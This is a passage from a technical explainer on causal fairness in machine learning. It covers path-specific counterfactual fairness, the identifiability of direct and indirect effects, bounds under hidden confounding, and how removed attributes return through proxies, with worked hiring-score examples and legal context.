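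Nabi and Shpitser's other test used the Adult dataset, which records the income and background of 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They ruled out the direct route from sex and every route through marital status. The constraint reduced the odds ratio along these routes from 3.16 to about 1, but accuracy fell from 82% to 72%.

Nearly all of that loss came from averaging over people's mediators rather than from enforcing fairness. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, repeated the experiment and got 73.4% accuracy with the tight limit and 73.8% with a limit so loose that it had essentially no effect. In an earlier version of the same work, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) describe 74% accuracy on this dataset as that of a dummy classifier, so the constrained model had learned almost nothing useful about individuals.

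The hiring example shows why. Its only features are A and the two mediators. The simplest version of the method models every mediator, so the firm would have to average over both. Everyone in a group would then get the same score, regardless of their experience.

### Correcting the applicant's record

Chiappa's alternative leaves training alone and corrects each person's data at the moment of decision. Take the applicant with A = 1, Q = 5 and N = 3, whose original score is 7.5, and suppose that only the experience route is fair:

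1. Infer the background term for neighbourhood: U_N = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. Recompute neighbourhood as if A were 0, keeping the same background term: N = 0 + 1 = 1.
3. Leave experience at 5, because that route is fair.
4. Compute the score with A set to 0: 2 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 9.5.

The applicant gains two points, one for each unfair route, and keeps everything individual about their record. Under full counterfactual fairness, their score would be 11.5, because the firm would also undo the factor's effect on experience.

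Real data rarely follow known linear equations, so Chiappa uses neural networks to infer the background terms. If the assumed equations are wrong, the inferred terms contain some information about A, and the correction fails to remove some of the unfairness. She therefore adds a training penalty that pushes the inferred terms towards the same distribution in both groups.

On the Adult dataset, this model reached 82.7% accuracy without correction. The corrected predictions were 81.2% accurate with no penalty, about 78% with a moderate one and 73.4% with the strongest. Chiappa considers the predictions fair at 78% accuracy because the inferred terms then looked similar for women and men. That check is reasonable, but it does not measure the unfair effect left in the predictions, so the result is not strictly comparable with one obtained under Nabi and Shpitser's explicit limit. On a German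 dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76.0% whatever the penalty, but the test set had only 300 people, too few to reveal a loss of a percentage point or two.

The clearest demonstration uses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 45.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, which suggested bias against women, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Chiappa and Gillam altered these records to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one that used only the fair route through department reached 67.9%. Their corrected model reached 67.1%, so it removed the added discrimination and lost little other accuracy.

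This experiment also showed that the method requires choosing a baseline group, because the correction normally treats everyone as a member of that group. In the altered data, the bias helped men and hurt women, so neither sex could serve as the baseline, and Chiappa and Gillam averaged over both.

### Choosing the routes

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to record these choices. It calls a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving in the Berkeley case, only the direct path from sex to admission is unresolved. If experience is resolving in the hiring example, the direct and neighbourhood paths are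 both unresolved.

This definition forbids a path unless someone can justify it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe the opposite default, which allows every path unless it passes through a variable that someone has marked as a suspect proxy. A path that nobody has examined is therefore forbidden under the first default but allowed under the second.

Data alone cannot determine which variables are resolving. Nabi and Shpitser note that a strength test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting, even if both jobs have the same causal graph. In their construction example, they accept the route from sex through the strength test and reject the one through an applicant's number of children. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise makes the choice depend on the field and on what the variables mean.

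People can dispute even the standard examples. Kusner and colleagues accept the department route at Berkeley because they regard the choice of department as under the applicant's control, even if cultural conditions influence it. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects could reasonably disagree. Nabi and Shpitser treat prior convictions as a fair route for illustration. But Kusner and colleagues describe a city where heavier policing of some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, although no race is more likely to break the law. A criminal record in that city carries the effects of policing into the prediction. The hiring firm's experience route has the same problem if earlier employers discriminated.

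The same mathematics can represent very different policies. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a university could represent affirmative action by setting a minimum for the effect of race along chosen routes, whereas an anti-discrimination rule would set a maximum.

Engineers also face a less obvious consequence. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a predictor without access to A generally cannot remove unresolved influences without removing acceptable ones too. The hiring firm could drop neighbourhood altogether, but it would then lose whatever neighbourhood reveals about the individual. To keep that information, it has to add A back with a coefficient that cancels the unfair part:

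S = 2Q − 0.5N + A

For the applicant above, this gives 10 − 1.5 + 1 = 9.5, the same result as Chiappa's correction. So correcting someone's neighbourhood is arithmetically the same as giving their group a one-point bonus. An auditor who changed only the A field would find a one-point preference for the second group.

### What the law treats as a forbidden route

The direct route corresponds roughly to disparate treatment. Nabi and Shpitser cite a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They express this question as the natural direct effect, which measures how the decision changes when A changes but the mediators keep their original values.

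Disparate impact covers the indirect routes, except those that the employer can defend as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that a causal analysis can separate the part of a disparity that business necessity explains from the rest. The hiring firm could defend the experience route if the job requires experience, but it would have more trouble defending the neighbourhood route.

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) treat business necessity as a yes-or-no choice for each route, so the hiring firm, with three routes, has eight possible policies. Excusing no route gives demographic parity, and excusing all of them gives predictive parity, which means that among people with the same prediction, the true outcome is equally common in every group. These two standards are incompatible whenever the outcome depends on group membership, and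 Plečko and Bareinboim present them as the ends of a range.

They also argue that the effect of A on the prediction along an excused route should equal its effect on the real outcome. If one year less of experience lowers actual job performance by one point but lowers the hiring score by two, the firm is exaggerating a legitimate difference, which a rule that only lists acceptable routes would miss.

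The law may also prohibit the correction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, and the +A in the corrected formula looks a lot like such an adjustment. A firm that tries to remove an indirect effect could therefore face a claim of disparate treatment.

American enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened as well. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give it low priority. The order could not repeal the doctrine in employment law, because Congress had written it into the 1991 Act. European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and lets an employer justify an indirectly discriminatory practice if it is a necessary means to a legitimate aim.

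### Whether anyone can switch race and keep the rest

All of these definitions assume that A is distinct from its effects, so that one can change A and ask what follows. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* A causal graph represents sex as a separate cause of features such as department choice. They argue that social relations and meanings of this kind are part of what makes sex a social category. If so, one cannot change sex while holding them fixed. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier argued similarly about race.

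They add that the features in a causal graph must keep a stable meaning, and often they don't. For example, an employer may read a two-year gap on a résumé as childcare if the applicant is a woman and as unemployment if the applicant is a man. Changing the name on the résumé then also changes what the gap means, so it is unclear whether everything else has stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose "constitutive" models instead. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that these diagrams show which practices and beliefs make up a category, so that people can argue directly about which practices are discriminatory.

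Kusner and colleagues reply that talk of changing race is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experiments that swap the names on job applications make one of these changes, to the employer's perception of race. They also argue that denying that race can be a cause would be counterproductive, because the claim that unfairness is real depends on plausible causal chains from race to outcomes.

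Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on race itself are hard even to conceive of, so they intervene on observable proxies instead, such as a name or the languages spoken at home. Their test requires the distribution of decisions to stay the same whatever value one gives the proxy. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) replaces interventional counterfactuals with a different kind. In its analysis of the law school data, the two approaches could lead to different choices of model.

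The objection is strongest against the arrows from A to experience and neighbourhood. The −1 in the experience equation is a claim about the career someone would have had as a member of another race, and it is hard to say which life that refers to. The objection is much weaker against changes to the firm's formula or a model's prompt, because an engineer can make the change and rerun the formula or model, although people may still disagree about what the result means.

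### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

When the hiring firm changed its coefficient on A to +3, the score satisfied both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are basically the same. If they are right, causal analysis adds little to a simple comparison of groups.

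They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity because it relies on background variables that are independent of A, which gives its predictions the same distribution in every group. For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's hidden trait as its output. A new predictor that returns this trait is counterfactually fair because the trait does not respond to A.

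Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first half for simple cases. That half can fail when a predictor uses features that are correlated with A but not caused by it. It also has no simple counterpart for path-specific versions. For instance, if the hiring firm keeps the experience route, a two-point gap remains.

Silva, one of the authors of the original definition, rejects the converse. Calling a number a hidden trait does not make it something that would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. His counterexample is a predictor that reports how far someone's test score X lies above or below their own group's mean, in standard deviations:

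Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores a person would get as a member of each group. Someone one standard deviation above their group's mean gets a prediction of 1. In the other group, their expected prediction would be ρ. If ρ is 1, their prediction stays the same and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, their expected prediction drops to 0.5, and the predictor is counterfactually unfair to them even though demographic parity still holds.

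The hiring equations implicitly set ρ to 1 by giving each person the same U_Q and U_N in either group, which is why the +3 coefficient passed both tests. With separate background terms for each group, the average scores would still match, but individual applicants would score differently in the other group.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a fixed causal model, and say their result applies to people who can choose their own model. Silva is therefore right about the definition, but their experiments deserve more weight. They compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple methods such as rescaling each group's outcomes to a common mean and spread. Two of the simple methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed, and kept people within each group in their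 original order. Silva objects, however, that the method they tested as Level 1 was really fairness through unawareness, which the original definition of counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

Their proof also shows that a firm could easily abuse the definition by writing its own causal model, which would let it present any predictor with equal group outcomes as counterfactually fair. Silva shows that a critic can choose a different causal model that fits the same data equally well but makes the same predictor unfair. Even an experiment could not determine whether the firm or the critic is right, because it would never reveal both of a person's scores.

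## When data cannot reveal the counterfactual

A coin is enough to show why no amount of data can settle the dispute between the firm and its critic.

### Two worlds with the same data

Let A be a person's group, let Y be 1 if they finish a degree and 0 if they don't, and let U be a fair coin that stands for everything else in their life. Now compare two worlds:

No-effect world: Y = U

Reversal world: Y = U XOR A

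XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. So in the reversal world, Y equals U in group 0 and the opposite of U in group 1.

| Coin U | Y if A = 0, either world | Y if A = 1, no-effect world | Y if A = 1, reversal world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of each group finishes a degree in both worlds, so survey results would be the same in either. Half of each group would still finish even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. Yet changing A alters nobody's outcome in the no-effect world and everybody's in the reversal world. The experiment can't reveal this difference because each person is observed in only one group, and in the reversal world the people who would gain from a change balance those who would lose.

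The average effect of A is identifiable here, because it is zero in every model that fits the experiment. But the experiment can't determine the share of people whose outcome depends on A, which could be anything from 0 to 1 because a population could mix people of both types in any proportion.

The range is narrower when the success rates are further from 50%. If an experiment finds rates p₀ and p₁ in the two groups, the share of people whose outcome depends on A is at least |p₁ − p₀| and at most the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁. For example, if the rate is 5% in both groups, the share can't exceed 10%. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses a pair of models with rates of two thirds and one third, which allow any share from one third to one. No experiment could distinguish the two models, but changing the cause alters everyone's outcome in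 one and a third of people's outcomes in the other.

Recording more variables does not remove the problem. Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which a company evaluates its employees' performance and then sets their salaries. X is gender, W is the evaluation and Y is the salary:

Additive model: W = −X + U_W

Reversal model: W = −X + (−1)^X U_W

Both models: Y = X + W + U_Y

U_W follows a bell curve centred on zero, so reversing its sign for one gender leaves the data unchanged. In the additive model, changing an employee's gender from 0 to 1 lowers their evaluation by one and adds one directly to their salary, so the salary stays the same. In the reversal model, the salary changes by −2U_W, so some people lose and others gain. Plečko and Bareinboim state that, in general, if A affects the outcome through any mediator, individual effects cannot be identified from observational data,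 even when everyone agrees on the full causal graph and nothing is confounded.

The same trick works on the hiring firm. Its experience equation was Q = 5 − A + U_Q. Replace it with

Q = 5 − A + (1 − 2A)U_Q

If U_Q is symmetric around zero, the new equation produces the same data as the old one. The earlier applicant with A = 1, Q = 5 and N = 3 scores 7.5. In the other group, they would have scored 11.5 under the old equation. Under the new one, they would have had an experience of 4 and still scored 7.5. So we cannot tell from any data whether group membership lowered this applicant's score by four points or had no effect, because that depends on which equation is correct.

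Few people would believe the new equation, since it implies that anyone who does unusually well in one group would do unusually badly in the other. That is a judgment about plausibility, and less extreme alternatives, such as the correlation of 0.5 in Silva's counterexample, are harder to reject on those grounds.

### When direct and indirect effects are identifiable

Averages over a population are easier to pin down than individual effects. To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, an analyst needs the average of S(1, M(0)), the score under A = 1 with the mediators left at their A = 0 values. Nobody is ever in that situation. Still, if the background terms of all the variables are independent of one another, and nothing recorded influences A, the analyst can compute the average from ordinary data:

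E[S(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[S | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0)

The formula takes the average outcome in group 1 at each value of the mediator and weights it by how common that value is in group 0.

Suppose the mediator is a degree, which 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have. In group 0, the firm hires 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without. In group 1, it hires 50% of those with a degree and 10% of those without. So it hires 40% of group 0 and 18% of group 1 overall. The formula gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The direct effect is 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 18 − 30 = −12 percentage points.

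Makhlouf and colleagues set out more general conditions, due to Judea Pearl, that allow for some confounding. The analyst must find recorded features Z, which neither A nor the mediators affect, such that three things hold among people with the same Z:

1. The outcome a person would have with A = 1 and M = m is independent of the mediator value they would have with A = 0.
2. The distribution of outcomes under A = 1 and M = m is identifiable.
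3. The distribution of mediator values under A = 0 is identifiable.

Experiments could in principle supply the distributions in conditions 2 and 3. But condition 1 relates a person's outcome under A = 1 to the same person's mediator under A = 0. No one can observe both, so an analyst can only assume the condition holds. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids such comparisons by restating mediation questions so that future randomised trials could test the answers. It also proves that its approach is closely linked to the older one unless the graph contains a pattern called a recanting witness.

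### One variable with two values

Suppose that an applicant's neighbourhood affects their experience, because some areas have more jobs. For simplicity, let A act only through neighbourhood:

A → N → Q → S

A → N → S

The firm accepts the route from neighbourhood to score through experience but rejects the direct one. To measure the accepted route alone, an analyst would have to give N its A = 1 value when computing experience and its A = 0 value when N enters the score directly, so the same applicant would have to live in two neighbourhoods at once.

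Avin and colleagues call N a recanting witness, after a witness who tells one story to one listener and a different story to another. A variable R other than A is a recanting witness if

- a chosen route leads from A to R,
- a chosen route leads on from R to the outcome, and
- another route from R to the outcome is not among the chosen ones.

Avin and colleagues prove that if the graph has a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment cannot identify the effect along the chosen routes. If the graph has no recanting witness and the background terms are independent, the experiments do identify the effect.

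The reason goes back to the coin. In the small graph above, the distribution of scores along the accepted route is

Σ P(S = s | N = n, Q = q) · P(Q = q | N = n′) · P(N(0) = n, N(1) = n′)

where the sum runs over n, n′ and q. Data can supply the first two factors. The third describes which neighbourhoods the same person would live in under both values of A, and that is what the coin example showed to be unidentifiable. In one of the examples that Avin and colleagues construct, two models agree on every experiment, but the effect along the chosen route is one sixth in one model and zero in the other.

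They also give a medical example. AZT, an early AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments may affect survival. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT. This effect is identifiable in their causal graph because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The corresponding effect for antibiotics is not identifiable, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness.

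Linear models are an exception. If the score adds up contributions from N(0) and N(1), its average depends only on the average of each, not on which values occur together in one person. A firm that doesn't want to assume linearity can use the theorem to choose a policy whose effect is identifiable. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that sorts the routes by their first arrow out of A. In the original hiring example, experience and neighbourhood each have their own arrow from A, so the firm can accept one route and reject the other. In the graph above, both routes start with A → N, so the firm has to accept both or reject both.

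### Hidden causes and disputed graphs

So far, the background terms have been independent. A hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of two or more variables, makes them dependent. Makhlouf and colleagues use the example of an automated system that decides which teachers to fire. The variable A is the starting level of a teacher's class, and the hidden confounder is the income of the school's neighbourhood, which affects both A and the decision.

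In an extreme version, all teachers in poor areas have weak classes and lose their jobs, while all those in rich areas have strong classes and keep theirs. The records would look the same whether the system was responding to the class or to the area. Makhlouf and colleagues give a numerical version in which two models produce almost identical records, but if every teacher had a weak class, one model would fire 13.5% of them and the other 12.5%.

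Unlike the coin worlds, these two models would give different results in an experiment, so a school district could find out which is correct by assigning classes at random. No one can assign race or sex at random. Sometimes a recorded mediator can replace the experiment. If A affects Y only through M, and the hidden variable affects A and Y but not M, an analyst can estimate the steps A → M and M → Y separately and combine them.

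Hidden causes can also create something like a recanting witness where the graph seems to have none. Suppose family wealth, which the firm has not recorded, affects both experience and neighbourhood. The two mediators then belong to what Makhlouf and colleagues call a recanting district, which is a set of variables that are linked by hidden causes and that A has arrows into along both a chosen route and an unchosen one. The effect through experience alone is then no longer identifiable without further assumptions such as linearity, even though A has separate arrows to experience and neighbourhood.

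People may not even agree on the causal graph. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) considers a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Its experts might disagree about whether race affects study time only through the need for a paid job, or about how to split a student's record into hidden traits and noise. They might also agree on all the causes but disagree about which causal routes are fair. A strict meritocrat, for example, would object to adjusting anyone's hours of study. Data could help with some of these disputes, but the one about fairness depends on values.

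### Bounds instead of a single answer

When the data don't identify an effect, they may still limit it to a range. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the tightest possible range for any causal graph with discrete variables. The method works because background causes, however complicated, can relate Y to A in only a few ways. If both variables are binary, each person has one of four response functions: Y is always 0, Y equals A, Y is the opposite of A, or Y is always 1.

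Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the shares of the four types, in that order. With no confounding, the data in the coin example require

r₁ + r₃ = 1/2 (the share with Y = 1 when A = 1)

r₂ + r₃ = 1/2 (the share with Y = 1 when A = 0)

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1, with no share below zero

The share of people whose outcome depends on A is r₁ + r₂. Finding its smallest and largest values under these constraints is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The share is 0 when r₃ is 1/2 and 1 when r₃ is 0. The method therefore recovers the full range between the two coin worlds.

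Bounds can be narrow enough to determine whether decisions are unfair. Wu and colleagues simulated a system of four binary variables with a recanting witness but no hidden confounder. The true path-specific effect was 0.1793, and their method bounded it between 0.1772 and 0.1836. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.2605 and 0.2656. They counted effects between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, so the new bounds prove that the decisions are unfair, which could not be determined from the earlier ones.

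They then added a hidden confounder and bounded the effect for people with particular recorded features. For one group, the true effect was 0.1507 and the interval ran from −0.4548 to 0.5452. This interval and the other three they report are all exactly one unit wide. An analyst would get the same interval knowing only that these people have a 45.48% chance of a positive decision without the change, and nothing about their chance with it. The data in this test therefore added no information about the counterfactual.

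Results on the Adult income data fell between these extremes. Wu and colleagues divided people into eight groups by age, education and marital status. By their threshold, the intervals showed unfairness in four groups and fairness in one, and left three undecided. The earlier method left four undecided.

The method also requires much more computation as graphs grow. A binary variable with k binary causes has 2^(2^k) response functions, which is over four billion when k is 5. For the Adult dataset, Wu and colleagues used seven attributes and reduced each to two values. They point out that only the variables responsible for the identification problem need response functions, which would make larger graphs manageable.

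### How much hidden confounding a predictor can tolerate

Bounds allow for the worst possible confounder, which may be far worse than any that exists. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how unfair a predictor could be if confounding were no stronger than a stated limit. They return to the law school data and proceed roughly as follows:

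1. Assume no hidden confounding, and estimate how race affects earlier grades and how race and grades affect LSAT scores.
2. Train a predictor on the individual remainders, which makes it counterfactually fair under that assumption.
3. Now assume that the two remainders have a correlation p because of some hidden cause, and re-estimate the equations.
4. Use the new equations to work out each student's counterfactual grades and scores, and feed these to the predictor.
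5. Average the squared change in its predictions.

If the original assumption is right, the predictions don't change. If it is wrong, step 5 measures the resulting unfairness. With three or more confounded variables, a computer searches for the worst combination of correlations within the limit. Experts then have to judge whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose quickly again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a survey of British health service staff, where they predicted health from race and three measures of satisfaction at work. In both datasets, their predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary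 predictors, one with access to race and one without.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's on the real data, not how much those predictions changed under the counterfactuals. An ordinary predictor could score badly just by using more information.

The method also does not solve the coin problem. Like the Level 3 predictor, it assumes that a person's remainders would be the same in either group. This assumption holds in the additive salary model but not in the reversal model. So a predictor could pass the test at every level of confounding and still be unfair to individuals if their remainders would have differed in the other group.

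### Fairness under several models or a partly known graph

Russell and colleagues don't try to decide which causal model is right. They train one predictor to be approximately fair under all the candidates.

Requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict, as the two experience equations show. Under the original equation, an applicant with A = 1 and Q = 5 must get the same score as one with A = 0 and Q = 6. Under the reversed equation, that applicant must get the same score as one with A = 0 and Q = 4. A score based on group and experience that satisfies both equations can depend only on how far someone is from their group's average, not on whether they are above or below it, so it would be useless for hiring. Russell and colleagues note that as the list of models grows, eventually only predictors that give everyone the same answer remain.

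They therefore allow a prediction to change by up to ε when A changes, and let it exceed that limit with probability at most δ. During training they minimise

prediction error + λ × Σ_models average of max(0, |change in prediction| − ε)

and look for the smallest weight λ that meets the limit for 95% of people under every model. They tested this on the law school data with two of the earlier models, one based on hidden knowledge and the other on individual remainders. They also tested it on the COMPAS records with two versions of a model of juvenile and adult criminality. On COMPAS, even with strict limits, the predictors were clearly more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained predictor as ε grew.

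This protects people only if one of the candidate models is close to the truth. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known models, with no explanation of where to get them. Adding the reversed experience equation to the list would also greatly reduce accuracy, so in practice someone has to decide which models are too implausible to include.

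Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, derive the possible causal graphs from data. Algorithms can learn part of a causal graph from the pattern of correlations, but they often can't determine which of two correlated variables causes the other. Zuo and colleagues therefore take all the graphs that fit the data and any background knowledge, and sort the features by whether the forbidden factor A affects them in every graph, in some graphs or in none. A predictor that uses only features from the last group is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is true.

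Zuo and colleagues show that if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute A, one can do as well as if the whole graph were known. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the way people entered the dataset did not bias it. The first assumption seems reasonable for race or sex, since someone's work experience doesn't cause their sex, but Plečko and Bareinboim doubt that protected attributes are so separate from everything else. They give the example of religious segregation, which can tie a group to a place without either being a simple effect of the other. Even a fully known graph may not help much in practice, because there may be no features that A leaves unaffected, as with Level 1 in the law school data.

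### Counterfactuals in the network and in the world

All these difficulties arise because we don't know the equations and see each person only once. Someone who has a neural network's weights faces neither problem. Suppose Y in the coin example is a network's decision, A is one field of its input and U is the rest. An engineer can run the network with A = 0, then again with A = 1 and the same U. One such pair of runs is enough to tell the no-effect world from the reversal world. If the network's answers involve randomness, the engineer can fix the random numbers or compare the probabilities.

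Makhlouf and colleagues cite the result that anyone who knows a causal model completely, including the distribution of its background variables, can compute any counterfactual in it. They add that this is usually infeasible because nobody knows the background variables. The input supplies these variables in a neural network.

Inside a network, an engineer can compute a path-specific effect even when there is a recanting witness. The engineer can save an intermediate activation from the A = 0 run and from the A = 1 run, then pass one value to one later component and the other to a different component. The activation effectively takes two values at once, which an applicant's neighbourhood never can. This gives the exact effect for that input, although such a mixture may never occur in ordinary use.

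Computing a model's scores exactly doesn't reveal what an applicant's other features would have been in the other group. If the hiring firm's score came from a network, an engineer could compute exactly how changing only the A field would alter this applicant's score. The engineer could also compute that the score would be exactly 11.5 with an experience of 6 and a neighbourhood index of 1, or exactly 7.5 with an experience of 4 and the same index. But the network's weights don't show which of these two records describes the applicant's life in the other group, because that depends on labour markets, schools and housing. If a language model writes the counterfactual record instead of an analyst, the record is still a guess.

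The same limit applies to interventions on a network's internal representation of race. If an engineer changes that representation in an early layer and the representation of experience changes in a later one, the network has learned to associate race with experience, perhaps from biased text. The size of that change does not measure how race affected this applicant's career.

How much this limitation matters depends on the factor. If the factor is a user's stated opinion, running the model with and without it shows the opinion's full effect for that prompt. For race, the same comparison shows only the direct effect. Race can also affect the decision indirectly, through a person's experience or neighbourhood, and any claim about those effects still depends on a causal model of the world.

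## How a removed factor returns through proxies

A firm that deletes race from its data and retrains its model can end up with exactly the same scores as before. Take the hiring score S = 2Q − 0.5N − A, and suppose that U_N is zero for everyone, so that N = 2A. Then A equals N/2, and substituting this into the formula gives

S = 2Q − 0.5N − 0.5N = 2Q − N

If a model is trained on the firm's old scores without A, its coefficient on N will change from −0.5 to −1, and every applicant will get the same score as before. A matched pair that differs only in the A field will get identical scores, because the model no longer has that field. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the common name for this, "redundant encodings", and the example of a bank whose system uses postcodes because it has no data on skin colour.

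Neighbourhoods rarely reveal a person's group so perfectly. Suppose instead that the two groups are equally large and that U_N and U_Q are independent, each with a variance of 1. The best linear guess of A from the remaining inputs is then (7 + 2N − Q)/9. A retrained linear model subtracts this guess where it used to subtract A:

S ≈ 2.11Q − 0.72N − 0.78

The gap between the groups' averages was originally 4 points. Deleting A from the formula without retraining reduced it to 3, but retraining raised it to 3.56. The penalty now also falls on some people with A = 0. Someone with A = 0, Q = 5 and N = 2 used to score 9 and now scores 8.33, because they live where members of the other group tend to live.

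Economists call this shift in the coefficients omitted-variable bias. The firm can avoid it by training with A in the data and then deleting A's term from the finished formula, which leaves the coefficient on N at −0.5. But this doesn't work if N determines A exactly, because the firm can't tell from the data how to divide the effect between them.

### Harmless inputs that combine

Removing N as well may not help, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose the two groups' averages on some input differ by half a standard deviation. If the input follows a bell curve in each group, guessing someone's group from it is right 60% of the time. With 25 such inputs that are independent within each group, the best guess is right 89% of the time.

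In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) found a proxy for race in a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. They removed the variables that directly measure race and trained the model on the remaining 90. They defined a community's racial composition as its percentage of Black residents minus its percentage of white residents. The strongest single input had a squared correlation of 0.73 with racial composition, but a weighted sum of 58 inputs had a squared correlation of 0.85.

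Inputs can together reveal a factor even when each reveals nothing about it alone. For a binary factor A, let R be a fair coin flip and let W = R XOR A. Neither R nor W is correlated with A, but together they determine it, because R XOR W = A. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example. Some years after a boys' school starts admitting girls, attendance there reveals little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with age still identifies the men who went there before the change.

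### Carrying the factor and using it

All these examples concern a proxy's capacity, which is how well someone could reconstruct A from it. A model might not use that capacity, just as it might not use information that a probe can read. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) treats capacity and use as distinct elements, and Weerts and colleagues base their test for discrimination on the same distinction.

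A single average can understate how much a proxy reveals about a removed factor. In the Adult income data, Weerts and colleagues measured the mutual information between sex and "relationship", a field that records a person's place in the household, as only 0.271 on a scale where 1 means that each determines the other. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are men.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for the most revealing value or range of values. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, flags an input X if

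max P(A = 1 | X in some region) ≥ T

A fixed threshold would treat small groups differently, because a region must provide far stronger evidence to reach 95% membership for a group that makes up 3% of the population than for one that makes up half. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence B, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members, and derives the threshold from the group's overall share π:

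T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With π = 0.2 and B = 19, T is about 0.83. In one simulation, the share of members reached 91% in a small part of the input's range, compared with 20% overall. The test flagged this input, although its correlation with membership was only 0.02.

Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged input instead of deleting it, by adding a correction computed from the model's other inputs. In Californian census data, the lowest levels of education were associated with the category "some other race". One adjustment reduced the group's largest share in any region from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

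Adjusting a column this way makes it less revealing by itself, but doesn't remove any information from the data as a whole. A flexible enough model could use the other inputs to work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original column. Testing the inputs one at a time can't detect this.

### Looking for the proxy inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search for proxies among a model's intermediate results as well as its inputs. They treat a trained model as a program and split it into two parts: a piece p₁ that computes some intermediate result, and the remainder p₂, which takes that result and produces the decision. The program has proxy use of A if some split meets two conditions:

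- The result of p₁ is strongly associated with A.
- Changing that result can change the decision.

Suppose a bank's applicants come equally from four zip codes. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, and everyone in b₁ and b₂ is Black. Half the people in each zip code express high interest in a loan and half express low interest. Here are three rules based on the cases that Datta and colleagues discuss:

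| Who gets an offer | Intermediate result | Its association with race | The decision's association with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in w₁ or w₂ | Zip code is w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 1 |
| People in w₁ or b₁ | Zip code is w₁ or b₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Interested people in w₁ or w₂, uninterested people in b₁ or b₂ | Zip code is w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0 |

The last rule makes offers to half of each group, but among Black applicants the offers go to those least likely to accept. An auditor who compares only offer rates by race can't distinguish this rule from the harmless one in the middle row.

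Datta and colleagues measure association by how well each variable predicts the other:

d(X, A) = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A)

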